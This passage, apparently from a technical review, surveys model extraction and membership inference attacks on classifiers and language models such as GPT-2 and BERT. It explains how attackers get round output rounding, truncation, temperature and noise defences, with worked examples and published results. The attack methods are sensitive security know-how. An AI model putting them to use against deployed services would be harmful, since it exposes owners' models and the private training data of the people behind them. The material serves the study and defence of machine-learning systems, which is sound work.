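The original CIFAR-10 models were only 6 points more accurate on training images than on test images, but their average loss was 71 times as high on the test images. Stronger regularisation reduced that ratio to 1.9. The difference in accuracy did not reflect how much larger the logit gaps were for members. The evidence that pretraining protects members applies only to the images used for fine-tuning, because the experiment did not test for membership in ImageNet.

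An attacker also has to choose a threshold without knowing which examples were in the target's training set, and in practice most candidates are not members. For the regularised CIFAR-10 models, Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold on reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, but the actual rate averaged 0.033 per cent. Members made up 91 per cent of the flagged images if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67 per cent if one in a hundred was. The images flagged at such low false-positive rates changed considerably when the researchers repeated the training, although the overall ranking was more stable.

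These results weaken the case that LiRA can reliably expose a typical member of a well-trained model's training set. They don't show that every member is safe, because the rates are averages over all members and can hide a few highly exposed examples, as Aerni and colleagues show.

The signal was also weak in a small language model. Carlini and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20 passes over about half a million sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of English text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA found 1.4 per cent of the training sentences, compared with 8.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. If one candidate sentence in a hundred was a member, only about 12 per cent of the flagged sentences would be members. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.001 per cent would raise this to about 48 per cent, but the attack would then find fewer than one member in a thousand. Jebreel and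 colleagues also cite work in which attacks on fine-tuned BERT, another language model, were less effective, especially at low false-positive rates.

LiRA would probably do worse against typical text in a large commercial model's training data. Such models are usually trained on most of their text far fewer than 20 times, and training hundreds of reference models of similar size would be too expensive. Unusual or often-repeated passages may be easier to detect.

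## Truncating, rounding and rescaling the probabilities

A model owner who still wants to return probabilities can return fewer of them, round them, or flatten them with a higher temperature. Shokri and colleagues found that these measures did little against membership inference. Their effect on extraction depends on how much they hide about the logit gaps and whether the attacker can choose queries that get around these defenses.

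### Returning fewer scores

If a service returns only the winning score $p$, the attacker can only narrow the top-two gap to a range, which is 0.95 to 1.64 for the photograph of the cat. When $p$ is below one half, the lower limit is zero, because the runner-up could have the same score. In a model with 1,000 classes, a top score of 0.4 means the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 6.50.

These limits hold for a single answer. An attacker who chooses the inputs can do much better by querying on both sides of a decision boundary. The logarithm of a probability is the class's own logit minus a term that all classes share:

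$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}.$$

The service returns $p_i$ on one side of the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$, and $p_j$ on the other. The attacker picks a point on each side, both close to the same boundary point, and measures how fast the logarithm of the returned probability changes along each coordinate. Subtracting the two sets of slopes removes the shared term and leaves the gradient of the logit gap, $\nabla z_i - \nabla z_j$.

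In the linear example with two coordinates, cat and ship tie at (0.8, 0.6). The slopes there are:

| | Along $a$ | Along $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the cat score, on the cat side | −1.36 | −0.94 |
| Log of the ship score, on the ship side | 1.84 | 1.46 |
| Difference | −3.20 | −2.40 |

The last row is the gradient that the attacker earlier obtained from full probability vectors. It is perpendicular to the boundary, and since the boundary is flat, the photograph's distance to the boundary is again 1. Once the attacker has found a boundary point, the method takes about two queries per coordinate. With labels alone, each coordinate would need its own binary search.

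A top-k output hides even less. The gaps between the listed classes are exact, even if the owner rescales their scores to sum to 1. Rescaling turns (0.721, 0.265) into (0.731, 0.269), but the ratio is still 2.72. Rescaling removes only the total probability of the missing classes. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes returns 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The other 995 classes share 0.02, so each trails the top class by at least $\log(0.60/0.02) = 3.40$. After rescaling, the attacker knows only that no missing class scores higher than the fifth, so the minimum gap falls to $\log(0.60/0.03) = 3.00$.

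A class missing from the list may still have the nearest boundary, as ship does in the linear example. In a classifier with more classes, a top-two output would omit ship for the photograph but include it once the attacker moved the input close enough to that boundary. The omission therefore means the attacker needs more queries, but it doesn't hide the boundary permanently.

For softmax regression, we can count the extra queries. Each answer with $k$ scores gives $k-1$ of the linear equations that the log-ratio method solves, while a full vector gives $K-1$. The ten-class digit model with 64 features has $9 \times 65 = 585$ unknown differences, so an attacker needs 65 queries with full vectors and at least 585 with top-two answers. Both figures are far below the 65,000 queries that Tramèr and colleagues used to copy the model from labels.

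Truncation also does little against an attacker who trains a copy, as Jagielski and colleagues found with the top five of 1,000 probabilities.

### Rounding the scores

If a service rounds its scores to multiples of $u$, each true probability lies within $u/2$ of the returned one. The resulting error in a logit gap is at most about

$$\frac{u}{2}\left(\frac{1}{p_i} + \frac{1}{p_j}\right),$$

and most of it comes from the smaller probability. The table gives the range of gaps compatible with the rounded scores for the photograph, treating each score's rounding error separately. The last column gives the largest gap that an attacker can read before the losing class's score becomes zero.

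| Decimals | Returned scores | Cat–dog gap (true value 1) | Cat–ship gap (true value 4) | Largest readable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.62 to 1.10 | at least 2.56 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.96 to 1.01 | 3.86 to 4.98 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 | 0.998 to 1.004 | 3.98 to 4.06 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.7214, 0.2654, 0.0132 | 0.9997 to 1.0002 | 3.997 to 4.005 | 9.9 |

Each further decimal reduces the error about tenfold and raises the largest readable gap by 2.3.

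Rounding therefore blurs the largest gaps first, and these often, but not always, belong to distant boundaries. With two decimals, the attacker who knows the slopes in the linear example would place the tie with ship at a distance of 0.97 to 1.24 and the tie with dog at 1.91 to 2.01, so ship is still clearly nearer.

Rounding removes more information from the answers of a very confident model. Rounded to five decimals, the median answer from Ullah and Khojasteh's overconfident CIFAR-10 target would be just a label. The median answer from their CIFAR-100 target would lose most of its small probabilities if rounded to two decimals. An attacker could not recover the lost probabilities by softening the stored answers.

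But the attacker can choose inputs on which the model is less confident. Where two classes have a probability of one half each, two decimals are enough to determine their gap to within 0.02. An attack on a linear model needs little precision. For the two-class logistic model with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, the three queries return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38 when rounded to two decimals, which give $w = (1.95, -0.98)$ and $b = 0.49$. With these values, the attacker calculates that the point (3, 1) lies 2.46 from the boundary, the same as with the true parameters. The match is this close partly by luck, and partly because the errors tend to shrink all the parameters together, and scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the distance.

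Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on the softmax regressions they had copied by solving equations. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to three or two decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies trained on the labels of actively chosen queries. At the time, BigML rounded its scores to five decimals and Amazon returned 16 significant digits, so neither service got any protection from its choice of precision.

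Decision trees reacted differently because the attack on them uses the confidence value to identify a leaf, not to measure a distance. Rounding makes two leaves more likely to return the same value, so the attacker may confuse them. For most of the classification trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. For two trees, one for tax patterns and one for sorting important emails, the attack weakened only when scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding did not weaken the attack on regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, because each leaf in the tested trees had a unique output.

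### Attacks that adapt to rounding

The cryptanalytic attacks on ReLU networks look much easier to stop, because they rely on tiny differences between outputs. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break their attack. Rounding breaks it too. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a spring 2026 MIT course report, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja ran the original attack program against small networks. It succeeded in eight of nine runs at full precision and in none when they rounded the output to multiples of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. This rounding changed the output by about one part in ten billion on average, so the defence seemed to have no drawback.

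They then designed an attack for rounded outputs. The original attack estimates slopes from steps so small that the output changes by less than the rounding unit. The new one takes the largest step that doesn't cross a kink. If the output changes by many rounding units over a distance of $2R$, the attacker can count the units and calculate the slope as

$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{(\text{number of units crossed}) \times s}{2R},$$

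where $s$ is the size of one unit. The error is at most $s/(2R)$, so a longer step gives a better estimate.

For example, the output of the earlier network with two hidden neurons has a kink at $x_1 = 0.5$ along the line $x_2 = 0$, and a slope of 7 beyond it. Suppose the service rounds the output to two decimals. Between $x_1 = 0.9999$ and $1.0001$, the output changes by 0.0014, so the attacker will usually see no change and conclude that the slope is zero. Between 0.6 and 1.4, the output rises from 6.20 to 11.80, which gives a slope of exactly 7. Between 0.4 and 1.6, it rises from 5.40 to 13.20, which gives a slope of 6.5 because the interval now includes the kink. The attacker can detect this mistake by querying the midpoint, where the output is 9.00 but a straight line between the two ends would pass through 9.30.

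Noman and colleagues' program lengthens the step until the output changes by at least 64 units, which limits the error to about 1.6 per cent, and shortens it whenever the midpoint test fails. It measures the gradient at points along many random lines. Where the gradient changes between two neighbouring points, the difference between the two gradients gives a neuron's weights up to scale and sign, as in the original attack.

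On networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, the new attack succeeded in all six runs when the rounding unit was $2 \times 10^{-6}$ or smaller. It succeeded in five of six with a unit of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, in one of six with $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and in none with larger units. With coarse rounding, the attacker needs a long step to cross enough units, but a long step is likely to cross a kink. More queries didn't solve this problem. On a wider network, the attack used 7.7 million queries at the finest rounding. With a unit of 0.008, it used 47.8 million and failed.

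Noman and colleagues used a loose definition of success, counting any copy whose average output error was below half the average size of the target's output. The best copies had errors of about one part in ten thousand, but near the threshold the errors ranged from 2 to 30 per cent. The 7.7 million queries for the wider network amount to about 2,300 per parameter, compared with about 30 in the 2020 attack on a much larger network. Rounding to nine decimals therefore didn't prevent extraction, but it considerably increased the number of queries needed and made the copies less exact.

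The report recommends rounding to units of about 0.008 as a safe setting, which changes the output by about 0.1 per cent on average. But at that setting, its one test on a network with two hidden layers produced a copy with an error of only 11 per cent. The error was almost the same at much finer rounding, so much of the copy's accuracy may come from the final layer, which the attacker fits to the target's outputs. Either way, the copy meets the report's own definition of success, which is enough to cast doubt on the recommendation.

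The comparison with softmax regression explains why rounding to the same number of decimals can stop one attack and have no effect on another. A linear model has no kinks, so an attacker can take steps of any size. In a ReLU network, the distance between kinks limits the step size, and deeper or wider networks usually have more kinks. Rounding the weights instead of the outputs protected the test networks much less, because a network with rounded weights still computes a piecewise-linear function whose slopes the original attack can measure. That attack still worked with 16-bit weights.

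Networks with smooth activation functions have no kinks at all, and Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measured their curvature instead. They attacked one block inside a small image classifier, with 64 inputs and 128 hidden units, to recover the directions of the weights that feed the hidden units. In one dimension, the attacker estimates the curvature from three queries:

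$$\frac{f(x+h) - 2f(x) + f(x-h)}{h^2}.$$

Rounding to four decimals can shift each output by 0.00005 and the numerator of the curvature estimate by up to 0.0002. The resulting error in the curvature can reach 2 with a step $h$ of 0.01, but is at most about 0.002 with a step of 0.3. A larger step also adds error because the curvature changes over the interval, but here that mattered less.

| Step $h$ | Average alignment with the true directions, outputs rounded to four decimals |
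|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 |

Without rounding, the attack reached an alignment of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Someone who tested the defence only with the original step of 0.01 would have concluded that it worked. The attacker can find the right step without knowing the true weights, because the recovered directions also fit the measured curvatures best at a step of 0.3. Each step tried takes another 8,193 queries, so trying all five takes about 41,000.

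Hasan and Vassilev assume that the attacker can send arbitrary inputs straight to an internal block and read its raw output, which ordinary prediction services don't allow. Noman and colleagues also rounded raw outputs. With rounded probabilities, the error in a logit gap depends on the input, so an attacker would have to choose inputs that keep both classes reasonably probable and avoid the kinks.

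Taking larger steps also has limits when the target itself calculates at low precision. Abad and colleagues tried stretching each measurement over the longest interval within one linear region, but at low precision this could make the estimates worse. Numerical error also affects the test for kinks, which leads the attacker to accept intervals that cross one. Wu and colleagues conclude from the attack on rounded outputs and from the label-only attacks that limiting precision doesn't generally prevent cryptanalytic extraction. These attacks do show that extraction is possible, but all of the demonstrations involved small networks, and rounding greatly increased the number of queries.

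### Changing the temperature

An owner can also return softmax probabilities at a temperature other than 1. This divides every logit gap by $T$ but, like any rescaling of the logits, moves no boundary. In a linear classifier, an attacker who solves for the weights from the log-ratios obtains every weight difference divided by $T$, and the temperature cancels from the distance:

$$\frac{(z_i - z_j)/T}{\|w_i - w_j\|/T} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|} = d_{ij}.$$

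If the logistic model with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$ returns probabilities at a temperature of 10, the attacker recovers $w = (0.2, -0.1)$ and $b = 0.05$. For the point (3, 1), the log-odds fall from 5.5 to 0.55 and the length of the weight vector falls from 2.24 to 0.224, so the distance to the boundary is still 2.46. The attacker doesn't need to know the temperature, or even that the owner has changed it.

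At full precision, temperature hides only the original scale of the probabilities. When the probabilities are also rounded, temperature changes which gaps the attacker can read. The next table gives the photograph's returned scores, rounded to two decimals, and the range of original gaps that an attacker who knows $T$ can infer from them.

| Temperature | Returned scores | Cat–dog gap (true value 1) | Cat–ship gap (true value 4) |
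|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | at least 0.53 | at least 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.97 to 1.02 | at least 2.58 |
| 1 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.96 to 1.01 | 3.86 to 4.98 |
| 2 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.93 to 1.02 | 3.79 to 4.07 |
| 10 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 | 0.81 to 1.35 | 3.74 to 4.38 |
| 100 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.33 | 0 to 2.94 | 0 to 5.97 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 makes the small gap about ten times less certain but the large gap more certain. A temperature of 2 helps the attacker most overall, because it moves the ship score further from zero while barely adding uncertainty to the gap between cat and dog. An owner who already rounds the scores may therefore undo part of that defence by moderately raising the temperature as a second one.

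At very high temperatures, every probability approaches $1/K$, and the uncertainty in each gap grows in proportion to $T$. At $T = 100$, cat and dog have the same returned score, so the owner would have to send the label separately. At very low temperatures, the scores reveal little more than the label, except close to a boundary. For the two-class logistic model at $T = 0.1$, the returned score is 0.00 or 1.00 unless the input is within 0.24 of the boundary. An attacker can find this strip with a short binary search and then solve for the weights from queries inside it. Near a tie, the scores in this strip determine the original gap to within 0.002, compared with 0.02 at a temperature of 1.

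### The attacker's own temperature

Owners also change the temperature for calibration, which is unrelated to security. Calibrating a model means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. An owner can choose the temperature that best fits a set of held-out examples, which is above 1 for an overconfident model. The higher temperature gives users more meaningful scores, but if the service rounds them, an attacker may be able to read more of the gaps.

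Attackers also use temperature to soften the returned probabilities before training a copy. For this they need only the differences between the logits, not the logits themselves. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that earlier research overlooked this option because softmax has no unique inverse, so an attacker can't recover the logits. Jagielski and colleagues had already used temperature scaling in black-box extraction in 2019, although the 2024 paper presents itself as the first to demonstrate it. In the 2024 paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a higher temperature made the copy learn faster and improved its final performance.

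*DeepTracer* (2025), which proposes a watermark for identifying stolen models, trained copies at a range of temperatures on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The copies generally became more accurate as higher temperatures softened the probabilities, but their accuracy fell slightly once the temperature passed a best value, which differed between tasks.

An attacker can apply a second temperature to the returned probabilities, which multiplies the owner's. If the service answers at a temperature of 5 and the attacker wants 1.5, they need a second temperature of 0.3, since $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. They apply it by raising each probability to the power $1/0.3$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. An attacker who doesn't know the owner's temperature can try several values and keep the copy that best matches the target on answers set aside for testing. If the service returns enough digits,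 the owner's choice of temperature therefore doesn't affect what the attacker can train on.

### Tests of temperature as a defence

*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) tested this defence on text classifiers built from BERT, a publicly available language model. The targets sorted news articles and blog posts by topic and rated the sentiment of customer reviews on Trustpilot. The attacker also started from BERT and sent as many queries as the target had training examples, using text from other news or review collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

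| | News | Blogs | Trustpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 79.99 | 97.07 | 85.53 |
| Copy, original probabilities | 71.95 | 88.16 | 85.33 |
| Copy, temperature 0.5 | 72.32 | 85.68 | 85.10 |
| Copy, temperature 5 | 72.48 | 86.73 | 85.33 |
| Copy, labels only | 69.11 | 85.57 | 84.60 |

A temperature of 5 made the copy of the news classifier slightly better and the copy of the blog classifier 1.4 points worse, and it made no difference to the Trustpilot copy. Even withholding the probabilities completely lowered the copies' scores by less than 3 points. The probabilities had less to add than in the image experiments because they covered only a handful of classes and the attacker's BERT model had already learned a lot about language. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, likewise found that no temperature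 defended BERT classifiers against extraction except zero, which is the same as returning only the label.

Softening the probabilities also made copies reveal more private details about the texts used to train the target. Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on each copy's internal representation of a text to predict the author's age and gender or, for news, which of five people the article mentioned. For Trustpilot reviews, average accuracy rose from 63.1 per cent with the original probabilities to 66.8 per cent at a temperature of 5. For news, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 84.2 to 88.7 per cent. When the target returned only labels, the two figures were 62.4 and 77.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that copies reveal more when the target's answers are less confident.

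Raising the temperature has a further drawback in models that write text, because it changes which words they choose, whereas it leaves a classifier's labels unchanged. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested this defence against an attack that compares the target's loss with a reference model's loss over many short stretches of text. Temperatures of 1.1 and 1.2 lowered the attack's AUROC by less than 2 per cent. A temperature of 1.5 lowered it by 8.8 per cent and reduced the share of members found at a 1 per cent false-positive rate by 39 per cent, but it also made the model's writing repetitive, incoherent and prone to drift off topic.

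### What honest users lose

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a reduced interface must still be useful to the applications that depend on it. Some restrictions wouldn't affect most users. For example, many applications could do without queries with missing features, which Amazon's service accepted. Some applications need only a label. Others use the score to decide when to pass a case to a person, and a label alone would be the same whether the probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

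Rounding to two decimals keeps that distinction but removes differences between rare outcomes. A fraud filter would return 0.00 for two payments with fraud probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0001. If each payment were 10,000 dollars, the expected losses would be 40 dollars and 1 dollar. Rounding to four decimals would preserve the difference, but it had no effect on the attack on softmax regression.

A high temperature can make the scores useless to anyone who doesn't correct for it. With three classes and a temperature of 10, the winning score exceeds 0.9 only if the top-two gap is at least 22, so an application that acts only on scores above 0.9 would almost never act. The owner could publish the temperature so that users can convert the scores back, but attackers could then do the same.

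## Adding noise to the probabilities

Attackers can largely work around rounding and temperature, because both change the probabilities in a predictable way. A model's owner can instead return a probability vector that looks plausible but is false. MemGuard does this to hide which records were in the training set, and other defences do it to spoil any copy an attacker trains on the model's outputs.

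### Early designs

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed the reverse sigmoid, which lowers high probabilities and raises low ones:

$$\hat p_i = \alpha\Big(p_i - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(p_i)) - \tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

Here $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ sets the size of the change, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the photograph's vector changes from (0.721, 0.265, 0.013) to (0.601, 0.263, 0.136). Before rescaling, a probability of 0.265 and a probability of one in a million both become about 0.3, so an attacker can't simply invert the formula.

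A copy trained on the false scores from 19,200 queries to a defended CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 36 per cent accuracy, while the defence lowered the classifier's own accuracy from 75 to 73 per cent. But when the attacker ignored the scores and used the labels, the copy agreed with the classifier on 78 per cent of images. Copying from undefended probabilities took 4,800 queries to reach the same agreement, so the defence only quadrupled the number of queries needed.

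*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes a defence that searches for the false vector that turns the copy's training gradient as far as possible from its true direction, within a limit on the total change to the probabilities. Suppose an untrained copy gives each of the three classes a probability of one third for the photograph. Mixing 60 per cent of the true vector with 40 per cent of a pure "ship" answer gives (0.433, 0.159, 0.408). Cat still has the highest probability, but a training step now raises the ship logit instead of lowering it, and the gradient for the logits has turned by 76 degrees. The actual defence measures the angle across all the weights of a stand-in network, because the owner can't see the copy.

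On a classifier of bird species, prediction poisoning lowered a Knockoff copy's accuracy from 65.1 to 41.9 per cent and the target's own accuracy by 2 points. However, it rarely reversed the copy's gradient. At strengths that kept a CIFAR-10 target within 10 per cent of its original accuracy, it turned the gradient by an average of only 25 degrees, even when the owner knew the copy's weights. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the heuristic search with a provably optimal one, which disturbed the gradient more. The attacker's best response to prediction poisoning was again to use only the labels. The CIFAR-10 copy still lost 9 points of accuracy, because the defence sometimes changes the label too.

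The defence that Kariyappa and Qureshi presented in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) misleads only on unusual queries. It treats a query as unusual if the target's highest probability, $p_{\max}$, is below a threshold $\tau$. A second model, trained to give wrong answers, supplies a vector $r$, and the service returns

$$\hat p = (1-a)\,p + a\,r, \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{1000(p_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

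The factor of 1,000 makes this act almost like an on-off switch. On a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the copy's accuracy fell to 14.3 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent under prediction poisoning. The target model's accuracy was 91 per cent in both cases.

The highest probability is low for unfamiliar images, but also for familiar ones near a boundary. With a threshold of 0.8, the person who sent the cat photograph would get a deliberately wrong answer. The defence also does little against attackers who have relevant images. *MISLEADER* (2025) describes existing defences' assumption that attackers lack such images as a major limitation.

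### Noise in proportion to the logit gaps

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every logit before softmax. The noise in a logit gap then has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. With two classes, a label that leads by a gap $g$ survives with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma = 1$, a gap of 4 keeps the label 99.8 per cent of the time, a gap of 1 keeps it 76 per cent of the time, and an input on the boundary keeps it half the time. Labels therefore flip first near boundaries. With more classes, every rival has a chance to overtake, and the exact probability is

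$$\int \phi(u) \prod_{j \ne i} \Phi\!\left(\frac{g_j}{\sigma} + u\right) du,$$

where $i$ is the winning class, $g_j$ is its lead over class $j$, and $\phi$ is the normal density. For the photograph this is still about 76 per cent, because ship is too far behind to matter.

The same $\sigma$ can ruin one model and barely affect another, because models differ in the size of their logits. Caliber therefore measures noise relative to $S$, the median top-two gap on a validation set:

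$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}.$$

If a model's logits all double, $S$ doubles too, and the owner gets the same flips by doubling $\sigma$. The owner can fit a curve of accuracy against $v$ and use it to find the noise for any accuracy they choose. Across 25 pairings of an image classifier with a dataset, the measured accuracy differed from the chosen accuracy by 1.1 per cent on average.

To test extraction, Wang and colleagues trained a target model on half of the CIFAR-100 training images and gave the attacker the other half, without labels. The attacker queried the target once with each of these 25,000 images and trained copies with three architectures. The researchers chose noise settings intended to keep 95, 85 and 75 per cent of the target's original accuracy.

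| | No noise | 95% setting | 85% setting | 75% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Copy, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| Copy, ResNet-110 (same as target) | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Copy, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

At the strongest setting, every copy was more accurate than the noisy answers it had trained on. Training averages out part of the noise, because the errors on similar images are independent. The target lost 16.8 points of accuracy, while the copies lost 8.6 to 10.8. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that a defence should reduce the copy's accuracy more than the target's, since otherwise the owner might as well deploy a worse model. Caliber would fail that test if every user received noisy answers, but Wang and colleagues intend it only for accounts that a detector has flagged, so other users lose no accuracy.

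They also tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice questions, adding noise to its scores for the answer letters. At the 75 per cent setting, two of three smaller models gained nothing from training on the larger model's answers.

Choosing queries near a boundary probably wouldn't help the attacker, because noise changes more of the labels there. At the 75 per cent setting on CIFAR-100, noise changed 42.6 per cent of all labels, but 72.8 per cent of the labels for the fifth of images with the smallest gaps between their top two probabilities.

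### Averaging the noise away

If the service draws new noise for every answer, an attacker can send the same input several times and average the log-ratios. Averaging $M$ answers divides the noise variance by $M$. For the photograph at $\sigma = 1$, sixteen answers reduce the chance of a wrong label from 24 to 0.2 per cent. In a separate run at the 75 per cent setting, where an undefended copy reached 60.5 per cent accuracy, averaging removed almost all of Caliber's effect:

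| Answers averaged per image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's accuracy | 50.0% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 60.4% |

Sending each of 25,000 images to the model sixteen times takes 400,000 queries. At Google's former minimum price, that would raise the cost of the attack from $12.50 to $200.

Returning only the noisy label doesn't prevent averaging either, because the attacker can take a majority vote. A copy trained on such labels reached 44.9 per cent with one query per image and 56.0 per cent with 64.

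The owner can make repeating a query useless by computing the noise from the input, so that the same image always gets the same false answer. With this fixed noise, sixteen queries per image left the copy at 50.3 per cent. But a slightly different image gets different noise, while its true logits are almost the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can average over these near-duplicates. They say this always takes more effort than repeating a query, but they didn't measure it, and for images the extra effort may be small because changing one pixel by 1/255 is enough to make a new input.

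Attackers already use a similar method against other defences. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a smoothing attack, which averages the model's answers for several altered versions of an input. This attack works best against noise that is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. When Orekondy and colleagues tried repeated queries with random cropping and mirroring against prediction poisoning, the copied models barely improved, because that defence shifts each answer consistently in a chosen direction and averaging doesn't remove the shift.

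### A limit for one input is not a limit for the model

Wang and colleagues prove that averaging is the best an attacker can do in the worst case when the only evidence is repeated answers to one input. To reduce the relative noise from $v$ to $v_{\text{use}}$, the attacker needs at least

$$M \ge \frac{v}{v_{\text{use}}}$$

queries on that input, whatever method they use to combine the answers. This looks like a minimum price for extraction, but an attacker who is building a copy doesn't need clean logits for any particular input. They can combine noisy answers from many inputs, because the same weights produced all of them.

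For example, suppose the service runs the two-class logistic model with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, and adds noise with $\sigma = 1$, fixed for each input. The attacker queries 10,000 different inputs once each, with every feature close to 1 or −1 at random, and fits a linear model to the returned log-odds. The noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1.41, but the standard error of each fitted parameter is only about $1.41/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.014$. At (3, 1), which the attacker never queried, the copy estimates the true log-odds of 5.5 with a standard error of about 0.05. Reaching that precision by repeating the query at (3, 1) would take about 900 answers, even if each had fresh noise.

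Deep networks have many more parameters, and the copy's architecture determines how well it can combine the answers. Caliber's copies recovered roughly 40 per cent of the target's lost accuracy in this way with one query per image. Wang and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a lower limit on the number of queries needed for extraction. *Model Privacy* (2025) studies this question for particular ways of training a copy, including nearest neighbours, polynomial regression and neural networks, and considers the worst case over unknown attackers.

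### Distorting the scores but not the label

ADS-C, the defence by Ullah and Khojasteh, adapts a method designed for language models and never changes the winning class. The owner trains a small proxy network as a stand-in for the copy. They compute the gradient of the proxy's average disagreement with the target, then make two frozen versions of the proxy, one moved a small step $\varepsilon$ along this gradient and the other moved the same step against it. For every class $y$, the defence compares the probabilities that the two versions give:

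$$\Delta_y(x) = \frac{\log p^{+}_y(x) - \log p^{-}_y(x)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

A positive $\Delta_y$ means that training the proxy to give class $y$ a higher probability would increase its disagreement with the target. The service adds $\lambda \Delta_y$ to the logit of each class $y$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. Most of the largest increases go to classes to which the target assigns low probability, so the false scores mainly misrepresent how the losing classes relate to the input.

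Without a further limit, this distortion also changes many labels. At $\lambda = 0.5$ on CIFAR-100, it changed 26.1 per cent of them and cost the target 12.2 points of accuracy but the copy only 5.9. ADS-C therefore reduces the strength separately for each input. If class $i$ is winning by a gap of $g_j$ over class $j$, and $c_j = \Delta_j - \Delta_i$ is the rate at which the distortion closes that gap, the strength is

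$$\lambda(x) = \min\!\left(\lambda,\; \min_{j:\,c_j>0} \frac{g_j - m}{c_j}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. The constant $m$, which Ullah and Khojasteh set to 0.05, is the smallest lead that the distortion may leave.

Suppose the photograph's values of $\Delta$ are 0 for cat, 1 for dog and 10 for ship. The gap to dog allows a strength of 0.95, but the gap to ship allows only $(4 - 0.05)/10 = 0.395$. At a strength of 0.395, the service returns (0.400, 0.219, 0.381). An attacker who trusted these scores would think the photograph was almost on the boundary between cat and ship, with a gap of 0.05 instead of 4.

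The table compares copies trained on the true vectors with copies trained on the false ones at $\lambda = 3$. The last column gives the accuracy the target would lose if the owner used the unlimited version to do the same damage.

| Dataset | Copy, true vectors | Copy, ADS-C vectors | Target's loss without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 51.80% | 32.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 29.95% | 27.5 points |
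| Tiny ImageNet | 47.84% | 34.51% | 22.2 points |

The copies lost 29.6, 17.4 and 13.3 points, while the targets lost nothing. But an attacker who trains on labels gets the same data as before. On the two CIFAR datasets, labels had worked as well as the true probabilities, so an attacker who discarded the probabilities would lose almost nothing. ADS-C might protect more against attackers with unrelated images, who depend more on the probabilities, but Ullah and Khojasteh didn't test this case.

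ADS-C preserves every label, so it doesn't move any decision boundary. An attacker can still find the boundary and measure the distance to it using labels alone. The limit also creates a narrow strip where the service returns the true vector, because the strength drops to zero when the distortion favours a class that trails the top one by less than 0.05. Between two classes, the distortion normally favours one of them, so the strip lies on the other's side of the boundary. An attacker could reach it by binary search and read the exact probability gaps there.

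Ullah and Khojasteh recognise that the undistorted answers lie near boundaries. Only about 0.4 per cent of answers were undistorted, and setting a minimum noise strength of 0.05 removed nearly all of them while lowering the target's accuracy by at most 0.3 points. They didn't test an attacker who searches for such answers. They also tried lifting the limit for a random tenth of inputs, which changes some labels. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the accuracy of the copy trained on labels from 47.0 to 38.5 per cent and that of the target by 6.4 points.

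### Learning to undo the distortion

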